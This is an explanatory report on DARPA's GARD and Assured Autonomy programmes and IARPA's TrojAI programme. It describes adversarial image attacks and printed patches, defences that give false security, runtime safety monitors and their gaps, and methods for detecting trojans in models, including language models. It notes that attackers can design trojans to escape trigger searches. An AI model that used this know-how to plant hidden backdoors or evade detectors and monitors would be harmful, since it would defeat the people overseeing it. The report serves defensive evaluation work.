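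If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At 99%, the radius rises to 1.16. The system estimates p from a sample, so it uses a deliberately low estimate, and the guarantee holds with very high probability.

The proof holds whatever method the attacker uses, but it covers only small changes. With a radius of 0.64, it covers changing every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by the same amount, up to just under 3 steps out of 255, whereas the usual test allows 8 steps. A sticker that turns a square of 5 × 5 pixels from black to white makes a change of size √75, or about 8.7, which is far larger than the radius. More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the pictures.

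DARPA wanted GARD's theorists to find performance bounds for realistic attacks. Bruce Draper, who took over from Siegelmann as programme manager shortly before the work began, discussed the programme in the Open Source Initiative's podcast episode *How to secure AI systems* in 2023, a year before GARD ended. He said that practice was still ahead of theory. Experts in encryption can calculate how much security a longer key provides, but people defending AI had no equivalent calculation. He also doubted that anyone could find one defence that would be "perfect forever".

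### Why testers must attack the defence itself

When a defence has no proof of robustness, its measured robustness depends on how hard the tester tries to break it. Real attackers choose their method after the defender has finished. They may obtain a copy of the system, or learn how it works by sending it inputs. Testers therefore need adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the particular defence.

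SHIELD, for example, defends image classifiers by training several models on images compressed as JPEG files at different levels, then taking a majority vote. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can include an attacker's noise, but an attacker who knows about the compression can look for changes that survive it. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) therefore retested the defence against attackers with access to more parts of it than the original study had allowed.

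Many published defences proved weak under such tests, often because they had blocked the attack program without making the model more robust. Most attack programs calculate which direction to move each pixel to increase the model's error. If a defence adds a step that hides this direction, such as rounding the pixel values, the program fails to find harmful images and the robust accuracy looks high. Those images still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the added step with a smooth approximation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that such defences give "a false sense of security".

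AutoAttack, now the standard test, combines four attacks. When researchers ran it on many published defences, almost all did worse than their original papers had reported. But AutoAttack is the same for every defence, so developers could end up with defences that work against it but not against other attacks. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks by outsiders.

Progress on defences has remained slow despite better tests. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), published in the same month as GARD's solicitation, called it "comparatively slow". *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about language models, says progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to an input, and attributes this partly to evaluations that were not rigorous.

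GARD's reliance on published attacks is questionable. The rule kept teams from inventing new ways to fool AI systems, but nobody can have published an attack on a defence that has only just been finished. DARPA did allow the team that built the testbed to adapt published attacks to each scenario, and planned to add attackers with full knowledge of the system in the third phase. A diligent tester could test defences thoroughly within those rules, but without a final report we do not know how hard the testers tried.

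### Image classification

Intel and Georgia Tech formed one of GARD's teams, with Jason Martin of Intel Labs as principal investigator, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks*. Martin also co-wrote *Robust Principles* (2023), a paper on designing neural networks that resist attacks. The paper's model ranks first in a RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 that Carlini reproduces in *Initial Query*, having classified 93.27% of unaltered pictures correctly and 71.07% under attack. Martin's co-authorship connects GARD with the model then at the top of the leaderboard, though it does not prove that DARPA paid for it.

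An attacker could still make this model fail on 22% of the pictures, in addition to the 7% it got wrong without an attack, leaving it correct on about 71%. The second-place model scored 70.69%. Both had trained on an extra 50 million synthetic images, so the new design may have added only about 0.4 points.

Results are worse on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. DARPA had asked for tests on this scale because it thought much earlier work used datasets that were too simple. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested the ImageNet version of the *Robust Principles* model on 1,000 pictures. The model scored 74.6% without an attack and 49.6% under AutoAttack, even though the attacker could move each number in a picture by only 4 steps.

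All these scores are for one kind of change. To see how well such defences generalise, *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard against several kinds and counted the worst case, which lowered the scores by an average of 23.5 percentage points. A loss of that size would take a model with a robust accuracy of 66%, about the highest in that group, down to about 43%.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out that training a model on several kinds of change at once generally makes it less robust to each kind than training on that kind alone. Developers also may not know in advance which kinds an attacker will use. GARD funded research on this problem, including *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021). The results in *Auto-ART* suggest that the problem was still unsolved five years later.

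### Object detectors and printed patches

An object detector finds and labels each object in a scene. An attacker can try to fool it with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed on or near an object. Such patches are closer to DARPA's military concerns than faint digital noise is. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek, by then deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, describes a sticker that could make a system mistake a tank for a school bus.

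GARD's researchers released APRICOT, a dataset of photographs of printed patches that make detectors report objects that are not there. *PAD* (2024) used it to test a defence that looks for patches of any kind and blacks them out. Only 2.27% of the attacks succeeded against this defence. A rival defence, SAC, did 0.1 percentage points better, but it had been trained on data from APRICOT, while PAD's was not trained on any patches.

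PAD seems less general than that result suggests, because it did much worse when *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested it on high-resolution pictures of traffic. It often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. NAPGuard, another leading defence, also had a 50% drop in one standard measure of how well it located patches.

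*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences against a printed patch in 540 frames taken with a phone. This time NAPGuard and an older method, LGS, effectively removed the patch, while PAD tended to mistake people for patches. In a driverless car, a defence that blacks out a pedestrian could be as dangerous as the attack. Which defence worked best therefore depended on the pictures, the weakness DARPA had set out to fix in 2019.

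However, the danger from patches varies with the setting. In the phone experiment, the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) found printed patches "entirely ineffective" in overhead images of a desert, and suggested that people may overstate the real-world threat. The finding matters to armed forces because they use many overhead images. But a failed attack is weaker evidence of safety than a successful defence, since somebody may design a better patch. Research on attacks has also continued with DARPA's support, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) acknowledges funding under GARD's solicitation number.

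### What DARPA reported at the end

In March 2024, Turek told an audience at a Washington think tank that GARD had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against noise and physical attacks, and that DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. DefenseScoop, citing budget documents, reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. DARPA's web page for the programme, *GARD*, lists goals and released products but no scores.

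The public record of GARD's results shows that DARPA at least partly met one of its three objectives, because the programme produced a common way to test defences. DARPA (2021) released the testbed, datasets and other tools about two years before the programme's planned end. The budget documents show only that the funding stopped as planned.

Turek's statement is plausible, but it does not answer the question that DARPA posed in 2019. The model with 71.07% robust accuracy beat the alternatives in 2023, which made it state of the art but not necessarily general, or good enough for a weapon or a car. DARPA could have settled the question by publishing the teams' DFOM and DIBD scores, the two ratios it had chosen to define success.

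### Where image robustness stands now

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The most robust model on each benchmark scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Attacker's limit | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 for each number | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total size of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 for each number | 75.13% | 44.78% |
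| ImageNet | 4/255 for each number | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four models date from 2024, and RobustBench listed nothing newer when Bunzel wrote in July 2026. Scores improved modestly during GARD's years. With the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, a model from 2020 scored 65.87%, the *Robust Principles* model reached 71.07% in 2023, and the current leader reached 75.28% in 2024. Many researchers outside GARD contributed to these gains, so the programme deserves only part of the credit.

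GARD's formula gives a rough idea of how far these models are from DARPA's targets. An undefended model gets almost everything wrong under such attacks, so the DFOM is close to the robust accuracy divided by the accuracy of an undefended model that is not under attack. For ImageNet, Bunzel gives a median of 83.12% for undefended networks of matching design, so the best DFOM is 62.12 / 83.12, or about 0.75. For CIFAR-10, the median is 96%, which gives about 0.78. Both would meet GARD's second-phase target of 0.7 but miss its third-phase target of 0.95. GARD's tests were different and included physical attacks, so its teams could have scored higher or lower.

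The final target may have been impossible to reach on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however large the models and datasets become. From a small study, it estimates that people also level off near 90%, because some of the permitted changes produce pictures that no longer match their labels. A robust accuracy of 90% would give a DFOM of 0.94, just below the target. Even if DARPA aimed too high, that does not explain why the best models are still 15 points below the predicted ceiling.

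Robust models also do worse when nobody is attacking them, which neither DFOM nor DIBD takes into account. Draper said in the podcast that developers give up "a little bit of accuracy" for robustness. In Bunzel's comparison with undefended networks of the same or similar design, robust models are on average 7.59 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit and 8.52 points less accurate on ImageNet, where they make nearly 50% more mistakes on ordinary pictures. A company that rarely expects an attack could reasonably decide that the defence is not worth the lost accuracy.

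Provable robustness tends to reduce accuracy even more. *LipShiFT* (2025) lists results for networks designed to allow such proofs. One scores 78.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 71.3% under attack, with the total size of the change limited to 36/255, or about 0.14. The best adversarially trained model scores 87.28% under attack, even though its attacker may make changes more than three times as large.

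DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) names adversarial robustness as one of three research priorities for a new programme, which will involve universities and the companies building the most advanced AI models. Those models are very different from the image classifiers of 2019, but DARPA would probably not have made robustness a priority again if it thought GARD had produced a general defence.

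## Did DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme deliver lasting safety guarantees for machines that learn?

There is no public evidence that DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme delivered lasting safety guarantees. Its teams built tools that found dangerous failures, and monitors that stopped a small aircraft when something blocked its camera. But proofs about such an aircraft still depend on assumptions about what the camera will see. DARPA does not appear to have published a final evaluation, so outsiders cannot check whether the programme met its numerical targets.

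### What "continual assurance" meant

When DARPA announced the programme on 16 August 2017, it argued against relying on trials (DARPA, 2017). Showing that a driverless vehicle is safe by comparing its accident rate with that of human drivers could take millions of trials and perhaps decades, because serious accidents are rare. *Assured Autonomy*, the programme manager's briefing to prospective teams, cited an estimate of 11 billion miles of driving, at a cost of $6 billion (Neema, 2017). Simulation is faster, but DARPA thought it offered little confidence about rare disasters.

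DARPA wanted "continual assurance". The programme's web page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines this as a process in which engineers show provisionally at design time that a system is safe and works correctly, then monitor, update and evaluate that assurance while the system operates. This kind of guarantee is allowed to lapse when conditions change, as long as the machine detects this and responds safely.

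The programme had four technical areas (TAs). TA1 covered design and verification, TA2 monitoring, and TA3 assurance cases that change during operation. TA4 teams supplied the vehicles and test problems, and DARPA barred them from the other three areas. DARPA planned 48 months of work from May 2018, in phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. HigherGov, a database of US government contracts, records an award of nearly $10 million to one contractor, HRL Laboratories, after 34 organisations bid.

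According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017), the solicitation had four aims: to verify larger systems, make monitoring cheaper, scale up assurance cases and reduce the number of trials. Neema put numbers on them in his briefing:

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
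| Size of system that tools can verify | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Computing resources that monitoring adds | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in an assurance case | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | One tenth | One hundredth | One thousandth |

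A dimension here is a quantity that describes the machine's state, such as its speed. The last row is the most ambitious, because it would leave only 10 to 100 physical trials. A vehicle that completes 100 trials without a failure could still fail in up to 3% of future trials, at 95% confidence. Any further confidence would have to come from proofs and monitors.

These targets were much looser than GARD's. Neema said they were for "illustration purposes" and asked each team to propose its own measures, so a team could do everything it had agreed to without meeting any of the targets in the table.

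### Calculating every state a machine can reach

Reachability analysis follows a machine from a whole region of starting points at once, whereas an ordinary test follows it from only one. Suppose a neural network steers a car. The software begins with a set of states, such as every position within a metre of the middle of the lane, and calculates a set containing every steering command the network could give from there. It then uses equations for the car's motion to calculate a set containing every state the car could be in a moment later, and repeats the process for as many steps as the engineers choose. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the engineers have a proof that the car stays safe over those steps from every starting point in the region, including those nobody tested.

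Exact calculation often takes too long, so the software uses sets that are larger than necessary. Take a tiny network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each of the two neurons can give any value from 0 to 1. If the software adds the two ranges, it calculates a maximum output of 2. But the output never exceeds 1, because the two neurons are never active together. If an output of 1.5 would be dangerous, the software cannot prove that the network is safe, even though it is.

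It can solve the problem by treating negative and positive values of x separately. In each half, one neuron always gives 0, so the output is at most 1. However, each neuron that needs such a split can double the number of cases, so 30 of these neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Better tools need fewer splits because they track how different neurons depend on the same input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these tools, including NNV from Vanderbilt University, which had researchers in the DARPA programme.

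### Monitors and changing assurance cases

A proof covers only the conditions that engineers described in advance, so DARPA also wanted monitors that notice when a machine meets something else. One common method gives each new image a strangeness score, such as its distance from the most similar training images. Engineers first calculate the scores of, say, 999 ordinary images that they kept out of training. If 4 of those are at least as strange as the new image, then

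p = (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005

A monitor that sounds an alarm whenever p is 0.01 or less will do so, on average, for no more than 1% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, that could still mean six false alarms a minute, so a practical monitor has to combine evidence from several images. The method also puts no limit on how many dangerous images the monitor will miss, because a network can fail on an image that looks ordinary. The network may also handle a strange image correctly, in which case an alarm is unnecessary.

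After an alarm, the machine needs a safe response. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, in which evidence supports narrow claims and those claims support a main one. Traditionally, engineers build it from design and test results before anyone uses the system. DARPA wanted software that could re-evaluate the case during operation. Some of the evidence would be "conditional", meaning it counts only while certain conditions hold.

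*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses the example of an aircraft that could leave the runway after drifting too far from the centreline, possibly because it cannot detect the runway markings. Suppose tests show that it follows visible markings reliably. If snow covers them, a monitor should report the change and the software should withdraw the test results as evidence. The claim that the aircraft will stay on the runway is then unsupported, so the aircraft should stop. This works only if the engineers anticipated snow or the monitor flags it as unfamiliar.

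### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Boeing supplied the programme with an experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet. A camera on the right wing takes pictures of the runway, and a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller then steers. In the version that *SAVER* (2024) describes, for a Cessna Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres a second, the rule is

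steering angle = −0.74 × distance from the centreline − 0.44 × heading error

An aircraft 2 metres off the line, with a heading error of 5 degrees in the same direction, would steer about 3.7 degrees back towards it.

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) also used a weaker requirement for aircraft that started up to 8 metres away. These had to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end of a 30-second simulation.

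Researchers from the University of California and Boeing ran more than 4,000 simulations with random starting positions, weather and times of day. TaxiNet met the weaker requirement in only 55.2% of them, and the aircraft left the runway entirely in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated failed runs with the aircraft's true position given to the controller, the controller always succeeded, so the network had caused the failures.

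Some causes of the network's errors were easy to find. It did badly in dim early-morning light, and it veered off where another runway crossed and the markings disappeared. Its poor performance on clear afternoons was more surprising, because the pictures were bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations in performance disappeared.

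They then retrained the network on a wider variety of simulated pictures. The best general version met the weaker requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, a fifteenfold improvement on the original. It still failed at the runway crossing. These results come from testing, despite the word "formal" in the paper's title. The team wrote the requirement in a formal language, but the simulations cannot rule out failures in conditions that nobody sampled.

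*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) revealed another weakness by mapping the starting states from which the aircraft would fail. The camera was on the right wing, so it had a wider view of the runway when the aircraft started to the left of the centreline. The network therefore received different images at equal distances on either side, and the aircraft could fail from one side but not the other.

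**What researchers can prove.** A proof about the whole system is much harder, since nobody has equations for every picture that a runway camera might take. Researchers can instead prove that the aircraft is safe provided the network is accurate enough. Suppose that, each second, the controller removes half of the distance that it believes separates the aircraft from the centreline. If the true distance is p metres and the network's error is e metres, then

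new distance = p − 0.5 × (p + e) = 0.5p − 0.5e

If an aircraft starts no more than 1.5 metres from the line and the network is never wrong by more than 1 metre, the aircraft is at most 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 metres from the line after one second. That is within the 1.5-metre limit, so the same argument applies to every later second. If the network can be wrong by 2 metres, the maximum distance becomes 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 metres, which exceeds the limit, and the proof fails.

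*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a more elaborate argument of this kind to TaxiNet. It uses simplified models, in which the controller and the aircraft move in discrete steps, to derive the assumptions about the network that would make the rest of the system safe. Somebody still has to show that the network satisfies those assumptions. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that this is difficult because TaxiNet learned from a finite set of pictures, while in operation the light and weather will differ and the camera will be imperfect.

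Another approach replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates pictures of the runway. Ladner and colleagues include a test of this kind in their competition. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. With so few inputs, software can try to prove that a property holds for every combination. But the proof covers only the pictures the second network can generate. If those pictures never include the aircraft's shadow, the proof does not cover the problem that Fremont and colleagues found.

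These results also should not be combined into one safety case. The 2023 work on assumptions describes a network with 24 layers, whereas *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters for the same kind of task. A proof about one version does not carry over to another, including a retrained version of the same network.

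### What the machines did in demonstrations

The first phase ended with tests in simulation and on real vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) highlights three successes.

In the air project, Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT on a small test aircraft. During a live taxiing exercise, the monitoring software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When the researchers added noise to the camera feed or obscured it, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. Collins Aerospace also simulated a defect in a learned component and used a monitor to intervene.

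HRL tested its tools with the US Army on a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. A learned component classified laser measurements as "ground" or "not ground", which let the vehicle find obstacles and drive around them. HRL had verified that the component satisfied certain mathematical properties. DARPA reports "significant performance improvements" over a baseline but gives no figures.

Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected structures on the seabed without a map. DARPA reports that the vehicle needed much less time and energy than before, and did in one mission what would usually have taken several. These are efficiency gains, so they are weak evidence of safety.

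The demonstrations showed that researchers could fit the tools to three very different machines, which is an achievement after 18 months. They are much less useful for estimating risk, because DARPA does not report how many trials the teams ran, how many hazards the monitors missed or how often they stopped a vehicle unnecessarily. A monitor that stopped the aircraft every few metres would also have passed the test with the obscured camera. Neema said that "important work" remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

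### Which targets can outsiders check?

DARPA's programme page gives no results from the second or third phase. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), an entry by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) from about when the programme was due to end, names a new project lead, William Martin, but otherwise only restates the goals. Not all the work finished on schedule. The end date of HRL's contract moved from May 2022 to September 2024, and the contract's potential value rose to $12.6 million. HigherGov's contract listing gives no reason for the changes.

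The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, the closest thing to a public summary, lists tools, academic publications and a community of researchers, including a competition in neural-network verification. DARPA kept its promise of publicly available tools at least in part, since its web page links to a portal for them. It also ended up with three kinds of test vehicle, one more than expected.

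None of Neema's four numerical targets can be checked from these documents. Checking the first would require DARPA to publish the number of dimensions and learned components in the largest system that the teams verified. Monitoring overhead and the number of items of evidence should be easy to measure, but the agency has not released totals. The reduction in trials is the hardest to establish, because it would require showing that a few trials plus a proof give as much confidence as tens of thousands of trials alone. The TaxiNet simulations found too many failures to show this.

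### How large a network can tools verify now?

Verification tools have improved a great deal, and the annual competition is a good measure of their limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of tasks. By 2026, the competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main contest, or 94%. It proved the required property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

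That score makes verification look easier than it is, partly because the competitors vote on which tasks count towards the main ranking. A network's size is also a poor guide to how difficult its tasks are. The largest network in the contest, a photograph classifier, has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allow changes to only a single pixel. The contest's two vision transformers, which share a basic design with large language models, have only about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

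Networks trained to be easy to verify can also lose a lot of accuracy. One such network in the competition classifies 57.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove its answer robust for 35.49% when each pixel value may change by up to the usual limit of 8/255. The best adversarially trained model withstands attacks within the same limit on 75.28% of pictures, but without a proof.

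Most of these tasks concern a single decision by a network. Controlling a machine is harder because each decision affects the next picture or measurement. One set of control tasks in the 2026 contest covers systems with two to six dimensions and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Neema's final target was 100 dimensions. The contest suggests that his target would still be hard to meet today, although it did not measure what DARPA's teams achieved.

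The tools can also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They would like future tools to produce proofs that separate software can check. Such proofs may become more necessary as AI systems write more of the tools. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it settled only 56 fewer tasks than the winner. The organisers list no errors for vibecheck, but results on one set of tasks cannot prove that the program is correct.

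### Do regulators accept this evidence?

Aviation regulators are still deciding what evidence to require. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply its general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, whereas DARPA was mainly interested in machines that operate with little or no supervision.

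Ladner and colleagues cite a 2023 report by EASA and Collins Aerospace on using formal verification for learned components. The report shows EASA's interest in these methods, but certifying an aircraft based on them would go well beyond studying them.

Continual assurance also fits badly with existing rules. Collins Aerospace explains that civil certification assumes engineers can completely specify and verify a component before anyone operates it. The kind of assurance case DARPA wanted would hold only under certain conditions, and software would check during operation whether those conditions were still met. The regulator would have to approve that software too, including any monitor that had learned from data what counts as normal.

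## How well could IARPA's TrojAI programme detect and remove hidden backdoors?

TrojAI's researchers could usually tell a trojaned model from a clean one when they had many similar models to learn from. Their best detectors beat IARPA's numerical target in all nine rounds of tests from June 2020 to January 2022. By 2024, results were more mixed. Detectors ranked every trojaned model above every clean one in a set of 12 language models, but did little better than chance on models that analyse network traffic. Removing trojans was less successful than detecting them, and the programme found no reliable way to clean a language model.

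### What IARPA asked for

In 2019, IARPA wanted software that could detect whether a finished model contained a trojan. IARPA's programme page, *TrojAI*, describes software that engineers can easily integrate and that works "quickly, accurately, and robustly" before anyone deploys the model. It gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their uniforms. A trojan could make the classifier treat anyone wearing a particular military patch as a civilian.

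The detector would not have access to the model's training data. Reese and colleagues explain that many organisations buy models or download them from public websites, so they cannot inspect the data used to train them.

Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International led the research. They competed in rounds, and each round used a new kind of model. The testers gave the teams some models labelled "clean" or "trojaned" and kept others hidden for the test.

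The programme added backdoor removal with its 2022 extension. A large model is expensive to train, so its owner may not want to discard it because of a backdoor. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a programme that aims to "detect and mitigate" attacks.

### Scoring a detector

TrojAI's testers first judged detectors by the log score in the original plan, which they call cross-entropy. A detector gives each model a probability, p, that it contains a trojan. The penalty is −ln(p) if the model does contain one and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, and the score is the average penalty. Suppose a detector examines four models:

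| Model | Truth | Detector's probability of a trojan | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trojaned | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| B | Trojaned | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| C | Clean | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| D | Clean | 0.7 | 1.20 |

The average penalty is 0.51, which is better than the 0.693 for answering 50% every time but misses IARPA's target of 0.347. A detector that gave the correct answer a 71% probability for every model would just reach the target.

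The other main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability of being trojaned than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the example, the detector misranks one of the four pairs of trojaned and clean models (B and D), so its AUC is 0.75.

Overconfidence can raise the average penalty (cross-entropy) without changing the AUC. If the detector had given model D a probability of 89%, its average penalty would have been 0.76, worse than guessing, but its AUC would still have been 0.75. In August 2020, an Indiana University detector had an AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19.

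Reese and colleagues write that the teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so the programme eventually made AUC its main measure. AUC is better for comparing methods, but a user cannot work out from it what probability should count as an alarm.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis, one of the two main ways TrojAI's teams settled on to detect a trojan, examines a model's weights without running the model. ICSI's software calculates statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. It does this for many models already known to be clean or trojaned, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier can then estimate the probability that a new model contains a trojan.

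Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, looked for a more specific trace. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger can turn any picture into a "speed limit sign", the row for that answer has to respond to an unusually wide range of features, so its weights tend to add up to more. Suppose the rows for five answers add up to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 6.0. A standard test for outliers, Dixon's Q-test, divides the gap next to the odd value by the whole range:

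Q = (6.0 − 2.2) / (6.0 − 1.9) = 0.93

If clean models of the same design rarely score above 0.7, say, this model is suspicious.

Weight analysis can be very fast. In a 2022 round on models that detect malicious PDF files, ICSI's software checked all the models in about ten minutes and had an AUC of 0.99.

Detecting backdoors by comparing models' weights is difficult when developers trained the models separately from scratch. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two such models can work in the same way but have their weights in different places. One of TrojAI's teams therefore sorted the weights by size before comparing them. On networks that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards information about position, and it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of image classifiers in TrojAI.

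Trojans are also harder to detect in larger models, because a trojan can spread its effect over more weights and the change to each one can be too small to notice. ICSI found that its detectors became less accurate as models grew, though it warned that larger models also differed in other ways. Even when weight analysis correctly flags a model, it gives the user only a probability and doesn't show what the trigger is.

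### Searching backwards for a trigger

Trigger inversion can provide more direct evidence. For an image classifier, the software takes some ordinary pictures of, say, stop signs and picks a wrong answer, such as "speed limit sign". It adds a pattern to the pictures and calculates how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the model's confidence in that answer. It then adjusts the pattern and repeats the process many times, trying to minimise

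error in producing the chosen answer + λ × size of the pattern

where λ sets how much the size matters. A large enough pattern will fool almost any classifier. If a small one works on nearly every picture, it may be the trigger.

The search is slow because it has to cover every combination of a true answer and a false one that the attacker might have chosen. A classifier with 100 possible answers has 9,900 such combinations. Purdue University's K-Arm takes 62% to 99% less time than two earlier methods because it concentrates on the answers for which the pattern is small or shrinking quickly.

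Object detectors are even harder to scan, because the scanner also has to consider where each object is. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, but TrojAI allowed only ten minutes. Purdue researchers built ODSCAN, a scanner that finished in a few hundred seconds.

Text needs a different approach because software cannot change one word gradually into another. Purdue's PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary, then adjusts those probabilities gradually to find likely triggers. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of these words. In tests on 3,839 text models, PICCOLO had an AUC of about 0.9.

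Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and always looks much the same. TrojAI's researchers showed that an attacker can design a trojan to escape this kind of search, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that a model is clean.

### Results from 2020 to 2024

For each kind of model, the table shows the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues report across the teams' two main methods, along with that detector's cross-entropy.

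| Date | Task of the models | Hidden test models per round | Best AUC | Cross-entropy (target: below 0.347) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 – Feb 2021 (4 rounds) | Classifying images | 100–288 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.30–0.34 |
| Mar – Apr 2021 (2 rounds) | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 480–504 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.26–0.31 |
| May 2021 – Jan 2022 (3 rounds) | Finding names, answering questions, summarising | 360–420 | 0.92 | 0.30–0.33 |
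| Aug 2022 | Detecting objects | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Sept 2022 | Classifying images | 216 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Dec 2022 | Detecting malicious PDF files | 120 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Feb 2023 | Detecting objects | 185 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| July – Aug 2023 (2 rounds) | Moving through a simulated world | 238–296 | 1.00 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Aug 2023 | Answering questions | 240 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Nov 2023 | Detecting malicious Android apps | 120 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
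| Feb 2024 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Apr 2024 | Generating text (large language models) | 12 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

By IARPA's own measure, TrojAI met its original goal for the image and text models of 2020 and 2021. Many of the scores beat the target only narrowly, but the methods may have been capable of more, because teams tended to move on to more experimental techniques once they had met a round's target.

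The goal was easier to meet in the tests than it would be in practice. In each of the first four rounds, the teams had at least 1,000 labelled models to learn from. A company that has downloaded one model from the internet would have far fewer. SRI found that its image detector became about 10% more accurate with each tenfold increase in labelled models.

The testers later reduced the number of labelled models, in some rounds to one clean and one trojaned example. According to Reese and colleagues, most teams adapted. One of the most successful methods trains several "student" models to imitate the suspicious one. If the original contains a trojan, its weights differ from the students' in ways that a statistical test can detect.

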